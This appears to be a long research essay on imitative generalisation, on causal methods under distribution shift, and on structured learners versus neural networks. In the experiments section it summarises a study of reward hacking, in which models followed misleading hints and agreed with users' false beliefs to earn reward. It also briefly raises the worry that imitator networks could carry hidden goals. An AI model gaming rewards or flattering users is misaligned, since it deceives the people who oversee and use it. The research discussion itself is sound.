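What is learned from D affects the answers on D* only through people's use of Z*. The final network trains on people's answers to a random sample of questions from D* and then answers other questions from the same set, so it faces no distribution shift. A reader asked whether this only moved the problem to the network that imitates people, since that network has a strange prior too. Christiano replied that people can answer as many randomly chosen questions from D* as the network needs, and that neural networks work well under those conditions. The method requires having the questions in advance, but not their true answers. If a new kind of question comes up later, people will have to answer a sample of those as well.

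Another reader worried that f would absorb facts about the world, so that the network's own prior would return. Christiano answered that f is trained only to match what people would say given Z, not the true answers in D. A fact therefore improves the predictions only if it is in Z, where people can judge it. By contrast, if a network explains a prediction after making it, the explanation may be unrelated to how the network reached the prediction.

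Z can spread probability over several hypotheses. For example, it might give equal probability to every value between two and three for the number of people that each person with a disease infects. The prior term then measures how much Z's probabilities differ from what people believed beforehand.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people labelling them are familiar with dogs but don't know the breed names. In D, every husky stands on snow, while in D* some stand on grass. One explanation of the labels is that any photo with a mostly white lower half shows a husky. Another is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf.

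The two explanations fit D equally well in her version. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the background explanation fits slightly better, because snow is easier to recognise than a breed:

| Log score | White background | Wolf-like dog |
|---|---|---|
| Fit to 1,000 training photos | −20 | −25 |
| Network's implicit prior | −10 | −15 |
| Total with the network's prior | −30 | −40 |
| People's prior | −30 | −12 |
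| Total with people's prior | −50 | −37 |

With the network's prior, the background explanation wins by 10, or odds of about 22,000 to 1. With people's prior, the dog explanation wins by 13, or about 440,000 to 1. Someone who has read the dog explanation will probably label a husky on grass correctly, and the final network will learn to do the same.

A few labelled photos of huskies on grass would also have corrected the ordinary network. If the background explanation gives the label "husky" a 1% chance and the dog explanation gives it 90%, each photo shifts the comparison towards the dog explanation by ln 90, or about 4.5. Three photos would outweigh the network's bias towards the background explanation. People's prior is therefore most valuable when nobody can obtain such photos.

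A large dataset can also outweigh human judgement. After 1,000 photos, the background explanation leads in fit by 5. If the lead keeps growing at that rate, it will reach 18 after 3,600 photos and cancel out people's preference for the dog explanation. Systematic labelling mistakes could produce such a lead, just as they favour the human simulator over the direct translator in the diamond example. Z could avoid this by including a good error model, if somebody could find one.

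People's prior is also hard to measure as a number. Barnes suggests asking people which of two texts is more likely to be true and fitting scores to their choices. This works when the choice is close. Under the usual formula, a score difference of 2 means that people pick the higher-scoring text 88% of the time. A difference of 18 means that they pick the other text about once in 66 million comparisons, so in practice the choices would show only that the gap is large. But the size of the gap determines how much contrary data is needed to overturn people's judgement. Christiano mentions asking for the ratio of the two probabilities directly, though few people could tell odds of a million to one from odds of a billion to one.

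### Searching through explanations

When a network trains on D directly, each example shows how to adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. A written explanation can't be improved in small steps like this, because changing one word may make no difference or may ruin it. Christiano expects the search for Z* to be harder than fitting a network, and the function f may be harder to learn too, since its answers have to change with Z. The search and the training of f also have to happen together.

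Christiano suggests having people propose explanations, or small changes to the current one, and training a network to imitate their proposals. The search could then make small adjustments to the network's internal numbers. It also helps that f only has to be accurate for texts similar to the current Z. Christiano was fairly optimistic that researchers could solve these problems unless they turned out to be impossible. However, the method will be competitive only if the search is nearly as easy as ordinary training.

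The answers also have to be competitive. A person who has read a few pages of background will do worse than one who has practised on D for years, and ordinary networks may do better than either. Barnes points out that even dog breeds are hard to teach in words, and that people who look for the features in a written description may do worse than people who recognise a breed at a glance. Diagrams would help with dogs, but it is much less clear what would help somebody understand how proteins fold.

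### When the explanation is too large to read

Christiano's original answer was to let Z grow to the size of a library and have AI help people use it. One form of help is *amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question by dividing it into easier ones for AI assistants. Another is *debate*, in which two AI systems argue about the answer in front of a human judge. The debaters could cite short passages of Z, so the judge would never have to read the rest. If Z ran to trillions of words, a network would produce any part of it on request, and nobody would write out the whole. Ideally, Z would be organised as a hierarchy, with simple summaries leading to more complicated material.

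Judging the plausibility of a whole library is much harder than looking up a passage. If Z contains 1,000 independent claims and each is 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 0.004%. Real claims also depend on one another, and somebody who sees only a few at a time can miss a contradiction. Suppose a taxi has room for two passengers, and Z includes, in different places, the claims that Ann, Bob and Carol each took it on the same trip. Any two of these claims can be true together, so someone who checked them in pairs would miss that all three can't be.

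In a later exchange with a reader, Christiano moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than the network. He expected Z to be about the same size, because a trained network's weights are already a compressed summary of D and Z only has to match what they contain. But he conceded that a competitive Z might have to "look quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that the proposal might only reframe the original problem. This is probably the most serious difficulty, because the method relies on people judging Z, and people can't judge a list of billions of numbers.

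Barnes considers making Z a network with notes attached. For example, people might note that a particular neuron detects dogs' ears or that the final one indicates a husky. They could then leave much of the work to the network. A blind person given only text would have to work through an image pixel by pixel, but could label it fairly easily with reliable detectors for floppy ears and fluffy coats.

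The notes can be wrong, however. Labelling the snow detector "husky" would not make the predictions on D worse. People would have to notice that snow alone activated it, without ears or fur, and give that Z a low prior. This takes a good understanding of how the network computes its answers. The proposal then comes close to *microscope AI*, in which researchers study a trained network and use what they learn without using the network itself. Barnes sees the main difference as being that imitative generalisation searches directly for something people can understand instead of extracting it after training.

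How easily people could judge a Z depends on its form. A physicist could assess a written statement of Newton's law, but the weights of the orbit network that Vafa and colleagues trained come with no such statement.

### When people's judgement is wrong

People's priors are sometimes bad. For example, many of Newton's contemporaries thought it absurd that a force could act across empty space. Data can correct this kind of mistake if the right explanation predicts better than the wrong one, but not if both fit the data equally well, which is when the method relies most on people's judgement.

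One defence of using human judgement is that no better prior is available. People can improve their judgement with AI assistance, and they can adopt a network's guesses on a subject if they come to think those guesses are better than their own. This makes human judgement a reasonable starting point, provided people can recognise when to defer.

When the method is used to learn human values, people's ratings would supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann called for, which behaviour alone can't. For example, people would reject a Z according to which someone wants to be ill and nearly always fails. But the people doing the rating are biased too. If nearly everyone shares a bias, they may mistake its effects for something people value, and rate the wrong explanation highly. Christiano suggests treating people as a source of reasonable priors while researchers study the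 machine-learning problems. He acknowledges that they will have to drop this assumption later, as with other methods that learn from people.

Even if everything works, the final network gives the answer that a well-informed person would give. That answer is much better than one from somebody who has never seen the data, but a well-informed person can still be wrong.

### Failures too rare to appear in training

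Removing the distribution shift doesn't rule out a rare disaster. In the comments on *Learning the prior*, Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a network that trains on N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same set. It gives a catastrophic answer with probability 1/(10N) each time. The chance of no catastrophic answer during training is about 90%, but the chance of at least one afterwards is about 63%.

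Christiano agrees that the method doesn't prevent this, but replies that it makes other safety methods usable. One is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system fail and train it on them. They can't do this without being able to tell a good answer from a bad one. With Z*, they would at least have a standard for judging answers, though they would still have to make the network meet it reliably.

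The same reply applies to images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Christiano expects a network trained by his method to be as vulnerable to these images as existing classifiers are, because those also learn from human labels. A reader raised a further worry, which nobody answered. The networks that imitate people's judgements themselves come from ordinary training, so if ordinary training can produce a system with hidden goals, one of these networks might have such goals and influence the choice of Z.

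### Experiments with explanations in plain text

There is little evidence on whether imitative generalisation works. In June 2026, a researcher commenting on a related paper called the method promising but underspecified, and knew of no empirical work on it. Some experiments, however, test parts of the idea.

The related paper *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible*, by Caleb Biddulph and colleagues (2026), concerns *reward hacking*, in which a system earns reward by exploiting a flaw in how its trainers measure success. Ordinary reinforcement learning stores such tricks in a network's weights. The researchers instead left the weights unchanged and improved the written instructions given to a language model. A second language model reads examples of the first model's answers and the rewards they earned, then proposes better instructions. The procedure keeps the best-performing instructions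 and repeats.

They tried this on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, half of the multiple-choice questions came with a hint towards a wrong answer, and the model earned reward for following the hint. In another, it earned reward for agreeing with the false beliefs of trusting users but not of sceptical ones. Instructions that caused frequent reward hacking usually described the trick explicitly. Reinforcement learning produced models that exploited the rewards about as often, but these models mentioned the trick less consistently in their written reasoning. Deleting the offending passages from the instructions generally reduced the hacking and improved performance on the real task.

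This is encouraging for the idea that people could inspect what a system has learned and reject the bad parts. However, in two of the three tasks, no set of instructions earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did, which is a small-scale version of the competitiveness problem. Deleting the bad parts didn't always stop the hacking either, because some harmless-looking passages still caused a little of it. Biddulph and colleagues also left human plausibility out of the search. Language models, rather than people, edited the instructions afterwards and applied them to each case.

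Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) also study priors over text. In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, they argue that successful instructions carry over to new examples partly because the search for instructions favours natural-sounding text. They measure naturalness by *perplexity*, which is how improbable a passage is under a language model, and derive performance guarantees that remain informative when data are scarce. But natural-sounding text can be false, as in "Huskies are the dogs standing on snow".

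*Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023) comes closer to a human prior. Its system considers hypotheses in ordinary language and translates them into computer programs to calculate how well they fit the examples. The prior probability of a program is

p(program) = Σ_NL p(NL) p(program | NL)

where NL stands for a hypothesis in natural language. The researchers fitted this prior to people's judgements without asking anybody to write down a hypothesis. So a learner can acquire at least some of people's preferences among explanations from data. But the aim was to reproduce how people learn from a few examples, and a prior that does this well will reproduce their mistakes too.

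## Whether causal methods generalise better in tests

If causal structure protects a learner against distribution shift, causal methods should do better than ordinary training in new environments. Researchers have tested this many times since 2020, and ordinary training has usually done as well or better. However, most of these tests used methods simpler than learning the full structural model that the proposal calls for.

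### Image benchmarks

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, introduced DomainBed, a benchmark of seven image datasets that each contain several environments. In PACS, for example, the environments are photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. A learner trains on all but one of a dataset's environments and then classifies images from the remaining one. They compared eight methods designed for new environments, including IRM, with plain training, which minimises the average error over all the training data, and found that none of the eight was systematically better.

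*Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) lists scores for five of the datasets. VREx, another invariance method, penalises differences in error between the training environments.

| Accuracy in the unseen environment | Plain training | IRM | VREx |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.5% | 78.5% | 78.3% |
| PACS | 85.5% | 83.5% | 84.9% |
| OfficeHome | 66.5% | 64.3% | 66.4% |
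| TerraIncognita | 46.1% | 47.6% | 46.4% |
| DomainNet | 40.9% | 33.9% | 33.6% |
| Average | 63.3% | 61.6% | 61.9% |

DomainNet accounts for most of the difference in the averages. On the other four datasets, plain training averaged 68.9%, IRM 68.5% and VREx 69.0%. The invariance methods did little harm there but showed no clear advantage. Results for IRM were similar on WILDS, a 2021 benchmark of shifts from real applications, such as tumour images from different hospitals.

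Newer work hasn't changed this conclusion much. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) still takes its baselines for plain training and IRM from the same PACS scores. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write that plain training frequently outperforms invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They give two reasons: the training environments usually don't reveal which features are invariant, and a predictor that uses only invariant features may be weak in the environment where people want to use it.

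The first problem is clearest when the shift is extreme. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) includes a test with three environments, labelled +90%, +80% and −90% for the strength and direction of a misleading correlation. On the two positive environments, plain training, IRM and VREx were all between 67% and 70% accurate. On the −90% environment, accuracy fell to 21.1% for plain training, 21.5% for IRM and 20.3% for VREx. A learner that had found the stable relationship wouldn't have failed like this. The two environments available for training differed only in the strength of the correlation, so the invariance methods had little variation to learn from.

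IRM's results also depend heavily on its settings, such as the strength of its penalty. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried three ways of choosing these settings on DomainBed's coloured digits. IRM's average accuracy was 70.2% when they used images from the test environment, 51.8% when they used held-back images from the training environments, and 36.3% when they left out one training environment at a time. So some settings worked much better than others, but the training environments didn't show which.

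These benchmarks test the theory imperfectly because they report average accuracy, while the theory's guarantees concern the worst case. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* warns that averages alone can mislead, and that datasets with only four or six environments have too few for a meaningful comparison of performance in the worst ones.

### Sixteen tasks with known columns

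A causal method that fails on images may not have found the causal features. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by using tables whose columns all have known meanings. They chose the causal columns themselves and compared classifiers trained on those columns with classifiers trained on all the columns.

The 16 tasks cover health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each divides naturally into domains, as environments are usually called in this research. One task is to predict whether somebody has a high income, with New England as the unseen region. Another is to predict unemployment, with people who lack a high-school diploma as the unseen group.

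Nastl and Hardt sorted the columns using published research and advice from a medical practitioner. They called a column *causal* only if it almost certainly influences the target and it is hard to argue that the target influences it. Their wider category, *arguably causal*, adds columns whose influence is plausible but uncertain, or runs in both directions. They also identified *anti-causal* columns, which the target influences.

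For diabetes, they classed 4 of the 25 columns as causal: sex, education, marital status and whether the person had ever smoked regularly. Obesity was only arguably causal, because diabetes treatment can cause weight gain. High blood pressure was anti-causal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

They then trained about 42,000 classifiers, using methods that ranged from decision trees to neural networks, and selected among them by accuracy on held-back data from the training domains. The results were the same in all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error:

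- Classifiers that used every column were the most accurate, both in the training domains and in the new one.
- Classifiers that used the arguably causal columns did better than those that used only the causal ones.

The causal columns gave lower accuracy, and they generally didn't reduce the drop in a new domain either. In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less with all the columns than with the causal ones. The causal columns had the smaller drop only when predicting deaths in hospital, where the classifier gave the majority answer for every patient.

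Classifiers using only the causal columns did little more than give the majority answer in seven of the 16 tasks. The strict definition often left very few columns, such as 5 out of 7,491 for deaths in hospital. The arguably causal columns are therefore the fairer test of the idea. In 15 of the 16 tasks, the drop in accuracy with these columns was statistically indistinguishable from the drop with all the columns.

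More surprisingly, in all five tasks that had anti-causal columns, adding them to the causal columns improved accuracy in the new domain. Yet on their own, the anti-causal columns predicted no better than the majority answer in the training domains, and in two tasks they did extremely badly in the new domain.

### Causal algorithms on the same data

Nastl and Hardt also tried methods that look for stable or causal relationships automatically. Eight tasks had enough training domains to test IRM, the VREx family of methods and three similar methods. None of these methods did better than standard methods that used the arguably causal columns.

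They also ran three algorithms that try to identify the causes explicitly: invariant causal prediction, PC and FCI. PC works out possible causal graphs from which variables are independent of one another once others are known, and FCI extends this to data with hidden common causes. They rarely found anything:

| Algorithm | Tasks where it could run | Tasks where it named any causes |
|---|---|---|
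| Invariant causal prediction | 6 | 1 |
| PC | 14 | 4 |
| FCI | 14 | 1 |

Some of the causes the algorithms named were wrong, at least by Nastl and Hardt's classification. Invariant causal prediction named two causes of unemployment, but one of them, whether the person had worked in the previous week, is much more plausibly a result of being unemployed. PC and FCI both named high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes. Classifiers that used the algorithms' chosen causes were never better than those that used the arguably causal columns.

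Nastl and Hardt might have misclassified some columns, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check this. They removed causal columns one at a time, added single columns to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random sets of columns in each of 14 tasks. In all but one task, none of these changes produced a classifier that did significantly better in the new domain than the one with all the columns.

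That task was to predict whether a student would answer a question correctly in an online learning tool, with different schools as the domains. The only column worth removing was the one for the skill being tested, such as rounding, and removing it improved accuracy at new schools. The skill is clearly a cause of whether a student succeeds, but its distribution differed considerably between schools.

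Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason why using all the features may work so well. If a new domain has the same kinds of people in different proportions, the best classifier for the old domain is also the best for the new one. Standard methods come close to that classifier on many tables, which leaves little for a causal method to improve. They also point out that causal effects vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved students' results in Tennessee, but much less in California.

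### Whether the assumptions held

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that these results don't contradict causal theory, because the data didn't satisfy its assumptions. For three of the tasks where the causal columns had done worst, they looked at Nastl and Hardt's measurements of how much each column's relation to the target changed between domains.

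Many of the supposedly causal columns were among the least stable. In the income task, income's relation to race and place of birth changed considerably. In a task about public health insurance, the same was true of age and of difficulties with vision and thinking. Many non-causal columns hardly changed. A classifier given every column could rely on these, so it isn't surprising that it did better.

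Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt either misclassified some columns or left out hidden factors that influence both the columns and the target. Hidden factors seem likely in data about people. Race and birthplace, for example, are related to family wealth and local discrimination, which the income table doesn't contain.

Some of the instability could also have arisen even if the theory's assumptions held. They imply that the target's relation to *all* its direct causes together stays the same, but its relation to each one can still change. Suppose an illness depends on smoking and age. Smokers will be ill more often in a town with an older population, even if smoking has the same effect everywhere. Invariant causal prediction tests columns in combination, so its results are better evidence that the assumptions failed. It rejected every combination in four of its six tasks.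 Even this isn't conclusive, because the income test used more than 100,000 records, enough for a statistical test to detect differences too small to matter.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt also say that their findings don't contradict the theory, and that its assumptions probably don't hold in data like theirs. They show that discarding everything except the known causes is usually bad advice, at least for tables like these. Machlanski and colleagues explain why the advice fails, but they don't offer a better method. They identified the stable columns by comparing the training domains with the test domain, which nobody can do before using a classifier in a new place.

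### When a link reverses

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal feature does win. They generated the target y from a causal feature x and several other features r:

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise

In training, s was 1. The predictor that used all the inputs did better when s was also 1 in the test, but the predictor that used only x did better when s was −1, which reversed the link between r and y.

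Suppose x and r are unrelated, the noise has variance 1, and b·r has mean 0 and variance v. With unlimited training data, the predictor that uses everything has a mean squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²v, and the one that uses only x has 1 + s²v. These are equal at s = 0.5, so using everything is better until the link has lost half its strength, whatever the value of v.

The simulation shows that a predictor should ignore features whose link to the target will reverse. Causal knowledge helps only if it identifies those features. The simulation doesn't quite show that causes are special, because r contributes to y in the equation in the same way as x.

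### A predictor of causes and a full structural model

Kostin and colleagues distinguish the different ways of using causal knowledge through an example with two causes and two symptoms of skin cancer. The severity of the disease, Y, is the sum of the two causes plus noise, and each symptom is Y plus its own noise. Every noise term has variance 1. In a new population, for the same severity, the first symptom is t units higher and the second is unchanged. The causes are also t units higher, but their effect on the disease is the same.

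Kostin and colleagues give formulas for the mean squared error of each predictor, from which these values follow:

| Shift t | Causes only | Causes and the stable symptom | All features | Full model, knowing t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3.11 | 0.33 |

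The error of the predictor that uses only the causes never changes, as the theory says. But this predictor does better than the one that uses everything only when t exceeds about 2.45, which is more than the first symptom's standard deviation of 2 in training. In Nastl and Hardt's simulations, too, using all the features was best unless a strong shift affected only the anti-causal features.

Someone who knows the causal graph and which symptom changed can use only the stable symptom. This halves the error, and it works better than using both symptoms once t exceeds about 1.22. Someone who also knows the size of the change can subtract t from the first symptom's readings and predict as well as if nothing had changed.

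DomainBed and the study by Nastl and Hardt tested learners that try to ignore unstable features. Neither tested a full structural model that could correct for a known change, as in the last column of the table. Their negative results are strong evidence against restricting a predictor to the causes of its target under ordinary shifts, but much weaker evidence against learning a full structural model. They do count against the idea that current algorithms can find the necessary structure, since the discovery algorithms found so little of it in datasets with meaningful columns.

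Partial causal knowledge can even be worse than none. Suppose the training data come from two populations that differ only in the first cause. Invariant causal prediction would correctly identify only that cause. A predictor that used it alone would have an error of 2 + t², which is higher for every value of t than the error of a predictor that uses every variable. Kostin and colleagues note that IRM and VREx would produce the same predictor as plain training here, because nothing in the two populations shows that the first symptom is unstable.

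How these results apply to AI safety depends on the size of the shift. Differences between regions or hospitals are usually moderate, and using all the features works well when the old correlations mostly hold. A capable system that searches for plans people will approve of could produce cases very unlike its training data, and correlations between approval and real value might then reverse. Causal structure should matter most under that kind of shift, but the test with the reversed correlation shows that existing invariance methods can fail there too.

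### Where causal ideas have helped

The best recent evidence that causal methods generalise better comes from intensive care. In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) trained models on several hospital datasets and tested them on others. One task was to predict a patient's creatinine level, a measure of kidney function, 24 hours ahead.

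*Anchor regression* is a compromise between plain training and strict invariance. It splits a model's squared error into a part from the average error in each dataset and a part from variation within datasets, then multiplies the first part by a number γ. When γ is 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ makes the model avoid errors that differ systematically between datasets, but the model can still use any feature that helps it predict.

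With γ above 1, a version based on decision trees had a mean squared error about 1% lower on four unseen datasets and about 3% lower on a fifth, from a children's intensive care centre. A linear version lowered the error by 1% to 3% on three datasets. Londschien and colleagues consider such gains substantial for this task, though a 3% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 1.5% smaller. The method also doesn't try to recover the causal graph, so its success is better evidence for preparing for moderate shifts than for learning the right structure.

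Nastl and Hardt themselves mention two medical cases where causal modelling might be useful. In the first, researchers trained models on hospital records from 2001 and 2002 and tested them on later years. In 2008 the hospital changed its information system, and with it how many measurements were recorded. Models that used the raw records became much less accurate, but models remained surprisingly accurate when experts had first grouped the different measurements of the same bodily quantity. Getting part of the structure right clearly helped here. The experts needed to know which recorded numbers reflected the same variable, but not how the variables influenced one another.

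In the second case, researchers used data from 78 American hospitals to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could safely stay at home. Patients with asthma died of pneumonia less often than others because hospitals treated them aggressively in intensive care. A model that learned only the correlation would class them as low-risk and might recommend sending them home without the treatment that had lowered their death rate.

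Acting on the prediction is an intervention in the strict sense, because it changes how patients are treated. The example is an argument for causal modelling, but it doesn't show a causal model succeeding in a test. Other researchers used it to argue for models that doctors can read, since a doctor who saw that a model counted asthma as protective would notice the problem.

### Choosing with a few labelled cases

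Causal knowledge can also help when people have a few cases from the new environment with known answers. Kostin and colleagues propose training one predictor on the old data for each set of features that might be invariant, and one on all the features. Their procedure then uses the new cases to choose among these candidates. If every candidate does clearly worse than a predictor trained on the new cases alone, the procedure uses that predictor instead.

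The number of new cases required is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the good candidates and the bad ones, apart from a minimum that grows with the number of features. Large shifts make the choice easy. In the skin cancer example, the error of the predictor with the stable symptom is 2.61 lower than that of the predictor with all features when t is 5, but only 0.08 lower when t is 1.5, so the second choice requires about 30 times as many cases. Kostin and colleagues prove that no procedure can reliably avoid this requirement. In their simulations, four labelled cases were enough for small and large shifts but often led to poor choices for medium ones, and eight gave much better results.

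Kostin and colleagues also applied the procedure to two real systems in which researchers had intervened on known parts: a light tunnel, which is a device with sensors and adjustable components, and a set of ten genes in human cells. They report that the results support their theory. In the gene data, invariant causal prediction accepted no set of features, probably because of the many unobserved influences, so they had to consider all 512 possible sets and use the labelled cases to choose among them.

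This is a practical way to use incomplete causal knowledge in a hospital, where doctors eventually learn what was wrong with the first few patients. It is much less useful for questions about human values whose answers nobody can check.

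## Whether structured learners can compete with large neural networks

Kostin and colleagues could consider every set of genes because their procedure only had to choose which genes to predict from, and nine candidates have only 512 subsets. A full structural model also has to specify which variables influence which others, so the number of possible models grows much faster as variables are added. The computation needed to search through them is one of the main reasons to doubt that structured learners can compete with large neural networks.

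### The number of possible structures

Two variables can have no arrow between them or an arrow in either direction. Three variables make three pairs, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to draw the arrows. Two of these are loops, which leaves 25 *directed acyclic graphs*, the kind causal Bayesian networks use.

| Variables | Possible graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
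| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |
| 20 | about 2 × 10⁷² |

A computer that checked a million graphs a second would need about 130,000 years to check every possible graph of ten variables. Each graph also has its own parameters to fit. Hidden variables add more computation, because nobody knows in advance how many to include and the learner has to allow for every combination of their values. A hundred hidden yes-or-no variables have about 10³⁰ combinations for each observation, and a model of what people value would consist largely of hidden variables.

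Ordinary neural networks avoid this search. Their builders fix the architecture before training, and each training step adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. An arrow in a structural model is either present or absent, so a learner can't change the structure in such small steps.

### Exact, sampled and amortised inference

*Exact inference* takes every graph into account without having to list them all. The usual score for a graph is a sum with one term for each variable, and each term depends only on that variable's parents. With ten variables, each has 512 possible sets of parents, so there are only 5,120 terms to calculate, and an algorithm can assemble the best graph from those. Silander and Myllymäki (2006), in *A Simple Approach for Finding the Globally Optimal Bayesian Network Structure*, showed that this works for slightly more than 30 variables. But 30 variables require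 about 16 billion terms, and each additional variable more than doubles that number.

*Sampling* starts from one graph and repeatedly proposes a small change, such as adding, removing or reversing an arrow. It keeps most changes that make the graph more probable and some that make it less probable. In the long run, the search spends time at each graph in proportion to that graph's probability, but it is hard to know how long that takes. If two good graphs differ by several arrows and all the graphs between them fit badly, the search may stay near the first and never reach the second.

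*Amortised inference* trains a neural network to do the searching. The training is expensive, but the network can then produce plausible graphs quickly. One example is the *generative flow network*, or GFlowNet, which Emmanuel Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. When researchers use a GFlowNet for causal graphs, it adds one arrow at a time and decides when to stop. Training aims to make each finished graph G appear with a probability proportional to

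R(G) = P(G) × P(data | G)

which is the graph's prior probability multiplied by how well it explains the data.

The network can reach the same graph by several routes. It can add two arrows in either order, for example, so a method that ignored this would count the resulting graph twice. A GFlowNet avoids this by treating probability like water flowing out of the empty graph. At each partial graph, the inflow must equal the outflow plus the amount that stops there, which is R.

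Suppose only two arrows are possible. The empty graph has R = 1, each graph with one arrow has R = 2, and the graph with both has R = 5, for a total of 10. Of the 10 units that start at the empty graph, one stops there and 4.5 flow to each one-arrow graph. At each of those, two units stop and 2.5 flow on to the graph with both arrows. That graph therefore receives 5 units and appears half the time, which matches its share of the total R.

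In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) tested the method on five variables and found that its estimates were close to the exact probabilities of all 29,281 possible graphs. They also applied it to simulated data with 20 variables, where training can visit only a minute fraction of the graphs, so the result depends on how well the network generalises to graphs it hasn't scored. A new dataset changes the reward R for every graph, so the network has to be trained again.

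### What happened to grammar

Even a good search may not be worth the effort. The sequence models that did better than tree-based ones in the example from Steinhardt and Evans were *n-gram* models. An n-gram model predicts the next word from the previous few by counting which words followed them in a large collection of text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that uses only the last two words, "the cabinet", will probably predict "is". A model that parses the sentence as a tree can link the verb to "keys" and predict "are". But sentences like this are fairly rare, and an n-gram model improves with more text.

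In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton argues that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their systems, which is satisfying and helps at first, but that progress then levels off. He says that general methods that use growing computing power eventually overtake these systems by a large margin. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and the two general methods he favours are search and learning.

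Sutton's argument is a serious warning against writing a model of human psychology by hand. It applies less clearly to learning structure, since searching through causal graphs is also a general method that improves with more computing power. His examples also all have a reliable score, such as who won the game, and more computing power can't replace that score when nobody can check the answers.

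The linguists may still have been right about the structure. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) recovered much of a sentence's syntax tree from the internal representations of language models with no built-in grammar. In this case, the successful method was to let a large network find the structure itself.

### Whether structure saves data

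The usual reply to Sutton is that data are sometimes scarce. A learner that starts with concepts of objects, collisions and goals should need fewer examples than one that has to discover them. Video games are a convenient test because researchers know the true rules and can measure how much a system has played.

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) made a strong case that structured learners can compete with neural networks in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their system, EMPA, represents a game as a short program that defines the kinds of object, how each kind moves, what happens when two objects touch and how to win. It uses Bayesian inference to find programs that explain what it has seen, and plans by simulating them. They tested it on 90 games in the style of early Atari titles and compared it with human players and deep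 reinforcement learning. EMPA learned new games within minutes of play, about as efficiently as people, whereas the deep-learning methods needed far more experience.

But EMPA received a description of the objects instead of pixels, and its hypotheses were written in essentially the same language as the games, so the model was well-specified from the start. The result shows how much the right vocabulary helps a learner, but not how a learner could find it.

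*AXIOM* (2025), a paper from the company VERSES, describes a system that works from pixels. Its four parts divide the image into objects, sort the objects into types, describe each object's motion as a series of simple movements, and learn how objects affect one another. Each part starts small and adds a new component when the existing ones explain an observation badly. Every 500 frames, the system also tries to merge components that do the same job. Merging lets it generalise from a few lost balls to the rule that it loses points wherever a ball hits the bottom of the screen.

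VERSES compared AXIOM with two neural-network systems, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten simple games of its own design, with 10,000 steps of play in each. AXIOM had a higher average score than both on six games, sometimes by a large margin. On Hunt, for example, it scored 206, against 4 for BBF and 6 for DreamerV3. It tied with the better of the two on two games and did worse than both on the other two, Cross and Drive. The paper states that AXIOM was better or "on par" in every game, but on Cross it scored −68 against DreamerV3's −27, which is too large a gap to call a tie.

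AXIOM is also small, with at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Its updates take about 18 milliseconds per step, and planning takes another 252 to 534. In total, it is faster than DreamerV3 but slower than BBF, which takes about 135 milliseconds because it doesn't plan ahead.

The games had plain single-coloured shapes, which made the objects easy to find. *AXIOM* acknowledges that its designers chose the basic assumptions about objects by hand and leaves Atari and Minecraft to future work. When the researchers changed the colours halfway through a game, AXIOM treated the objects as new types and had to learn their behaviour again. It recovered more easily if somebody had told it beforehand to identify objects by shape, which worked because that person knew what kind of shift was coming.

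### World models written as programs

Large language models can write programs, which offers another way to search. *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) describes an agent that uses a language model to write the rules of the agent's environment in Python. According to the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the agent plans with the current program and acts, and when a prediction fails, the language model revises the program in response. The agent also prefers programs that imply it could reach a reward, which encourages it to explore.

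Once the program is written, running it takes little compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that WorldCoder no longer has to consult the language model while planning. Writing the program can take a lot of compute, though. According to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), systems of this kind are often computationally demanding to run because they repeatedly write, correct and query their simulators.

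Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in small grid worlds and on planning tasks described in text, and found that it needed less experience than deep reinforcement learning. It is hard to go much further with a single program, because a change that corrects one rule can break another. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, therefore divide the world model into hundreds of small programs, which they call experts. Each expert i gives a probability p_i for the next observation, and the system multiplies these together:

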